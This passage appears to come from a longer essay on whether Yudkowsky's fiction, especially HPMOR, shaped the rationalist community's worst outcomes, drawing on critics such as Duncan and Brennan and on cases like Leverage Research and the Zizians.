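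She mentions HPMOR only once in her reply, sarcastically, as one of Yudkowsky's "literary masterpieces." She says more about the basilisk, which she calls a great story, though she concedes that it frightened few people and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it. Her account is therefore evidence about whom some rationalists associated with, but not that the novel led anyone toward neoreaction. Several rationalists answered her in kind. Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction* describes one attempt to deconstruct her and another, in about ten parts, to imitate her literary style.

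### The autumn of 2026

Interest in the community's origins rose after September 8, 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that nobody can weigh this warning without knowing the subculture behind it, which believes it thinks more clearly than everyone else. He accuses the subculture of producing "salvation stories," titles one section "The gospel according to Harry Potter," and describes HPMOR as a recruiting pipeline.

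Duncan's most striking evidence is the Secular Solstice held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, many of whom work on building or containing AI. A choir sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one as songs and speeches moved from humanity's distant past toward its future. Raymond Arnold, who created the event in 2011 and helps run LessWrong, sat on the edge of the stage and said, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan points out that the evening supplied what religions have always supplied, including a shared story about humanity's place in the universe.

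The comparison with religion is fair, and Arnold has called himself something like a village priest. But people confident that they had been chosen to save the world would be unlikely to tell one another that they expected to fail. The mood Duncan describes is closer to mourning. It is also reasonable to ask who is giving a warning you can't check yourself, though this one doesn't come only from a fan fiction. Coxon had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave up equity that would have vested two months later.

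Other hostile writing mentions the fiction mainly for effect. Gyges (2026), who wants people from this community kept away from policy, calls Yudkowsky "a fan fiction author" as an insult. Anthea's critical podcast, *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, does start with the first chapter of HPMOR, and its hosts find themselves sympathizing with Harry's aunt Petunia. The podcast's slogan describes HPMOR as "the Harry Potter fanfic that created the modern world," a stronger claim than the novel's admirers have made.

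### Groups that went wrong

The most serious version of the charge concerns several small groups that formed around the rationalist community and harmed their members or others. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knew many of them personally, which made them more willing to talk but makes the account less independent than an outsider's.

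The article covers three groups in detail.

- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members took part of their philosophy from *Mage: The Ascension*, a commercial role-playing game in which characters reshape reality through belief.
- Leverage Research was an organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Some of its teams ended up fighting one another with occult rituals.
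- The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have links to six violent deaths.

Black Lotus is the clearest case of a group using fiction directly. Its game was supposed to help members ignore social norms and take charge of their lives. The group's leader supposedly understood the system best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. But one member said the camp had produced beautiful experiences when he wasn't there. The game was the same in his absence, so it can't explain the harm by itself.

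Researchers at Leverage began by using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes they thought could pass from one person to another. Over time, and without the influence of any novel, many of them came to take the metaphor literally and to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. People had to work around each other's beliefs about demons to decide who would pick up the groceries.

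Brennan is cautious about the Zizians because the group has no former members to interview. Even so, Brennan is sure that their violence followed from an obscure version of decision theory, under which they should always escalate when threatened, and which they had argued for coherently for years. The man accused of killing a witness against several of them seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. It is therefore hard to blame everything on pressure from other members, but he was reading essays rather than stories.

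*Project Lawful* also teaches decision theory, but unlike a policy of always escalating, Keltham's rule for answering unfair offers limits how often people refuse.

Brennan mentions HPMOR in one sentence, to say that early rationalist writing, both the novel and the Sequences, emphasized "the lone hero, standing defiantly against an uncaring world." Real work on the world's problems involves paperwork and small changes to code. Most rationalists get used to this, but some want heroism on the scale of the threat. The Zizians and the researchers at Leverage felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that their beliefs offered "a story in which they matter," which justified strange behavior and made an argument about washing the dishes feel as momentous as a gunfight.

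This is a plausible account of why the self-image appeals to people, but it isn't specific to the novel. Brennan puts more weight on the Sequences, which implicitly promise that anyone who learns to think properly can join a small elite shaping the future. Many of the people who came looking for that were ill, poor or estranged from their families, and so less able to leave a bad group. Other causes include isolation, secrecy, ten-hour conversations about one another's motives, and the belief that nothing but AI is worth caring about. Hundreds of people reached LessWrong through HPMOR, and far more of them should have ended up in groups like these if stories about lone heroes were enough to draw people in.

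Brennan also describes Benton House, an early group house for talented young rationalists who believed much the same things and did well. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Another resident started writing a rationalist novel. Brennan attributes the difference to the healthier groups having goals they could visibly fail at, such as getting a job or building a dome in the desert.

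Nobody has established that rationalists produce more of these groups than other communities of young idealists do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional," since a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention than one without.

### What readers did with the heroes

Most readers probably took something much smaller from these books. A blogger who had finished HPMOR for the second time in 2012 simply thought it was amazing. The producer of the audio version had worried that Hermione's storyline meant that people who aren't heroes are failures. He had changed his mind by the time of HPMOR Podcast's *(68) Production Notes*, because Hermione remains a supporting character who becomes much better at being herself. He thought the message might instead be to do your best at whatever you are, and admitted that he tends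 to identify too closely with fictional characters.

Defenders can add that arrogance often ends badly in these stories, so readers who take them as advice should become less eager to save the world alone. Lawrence and the programmer in *Failed Utopia* both cause disasters they were sure they could prevent, and even the Confessor in *Three Worlds Collide* is uneasy about his own and the crew's certainty.

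The parables give the critics a stronger case than HPMOR does. Their arrogant characters are nearly always the ones who dismiss the danger, such as Pastus the sparrow, Mr. Humman and Trapaucius, while Scronkfinkle, Tessa and Klurl see what nobody around them can. A reader who already worries about AI can enjoy watching proud characters fail without ever questioning her own pride.

Many other movements have had heroes and believed that a few people must act before it is too late, including abolitionism and the early campaign against nuclear weapons. Such a self-image can accompany good work, but Harry's speech about heroic responsibility is still dangerous because it tells people that rules are no excuse when the stakes are high enough. Brennan recommends that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions," meaning things such as murder that you shouldn't do even if you have a really good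 argument for doing them. Yudkowsky had defended such injunctions on Overcoming Bias in 2008, before he began HPMOR, but Harry's speech doesn't mention them.
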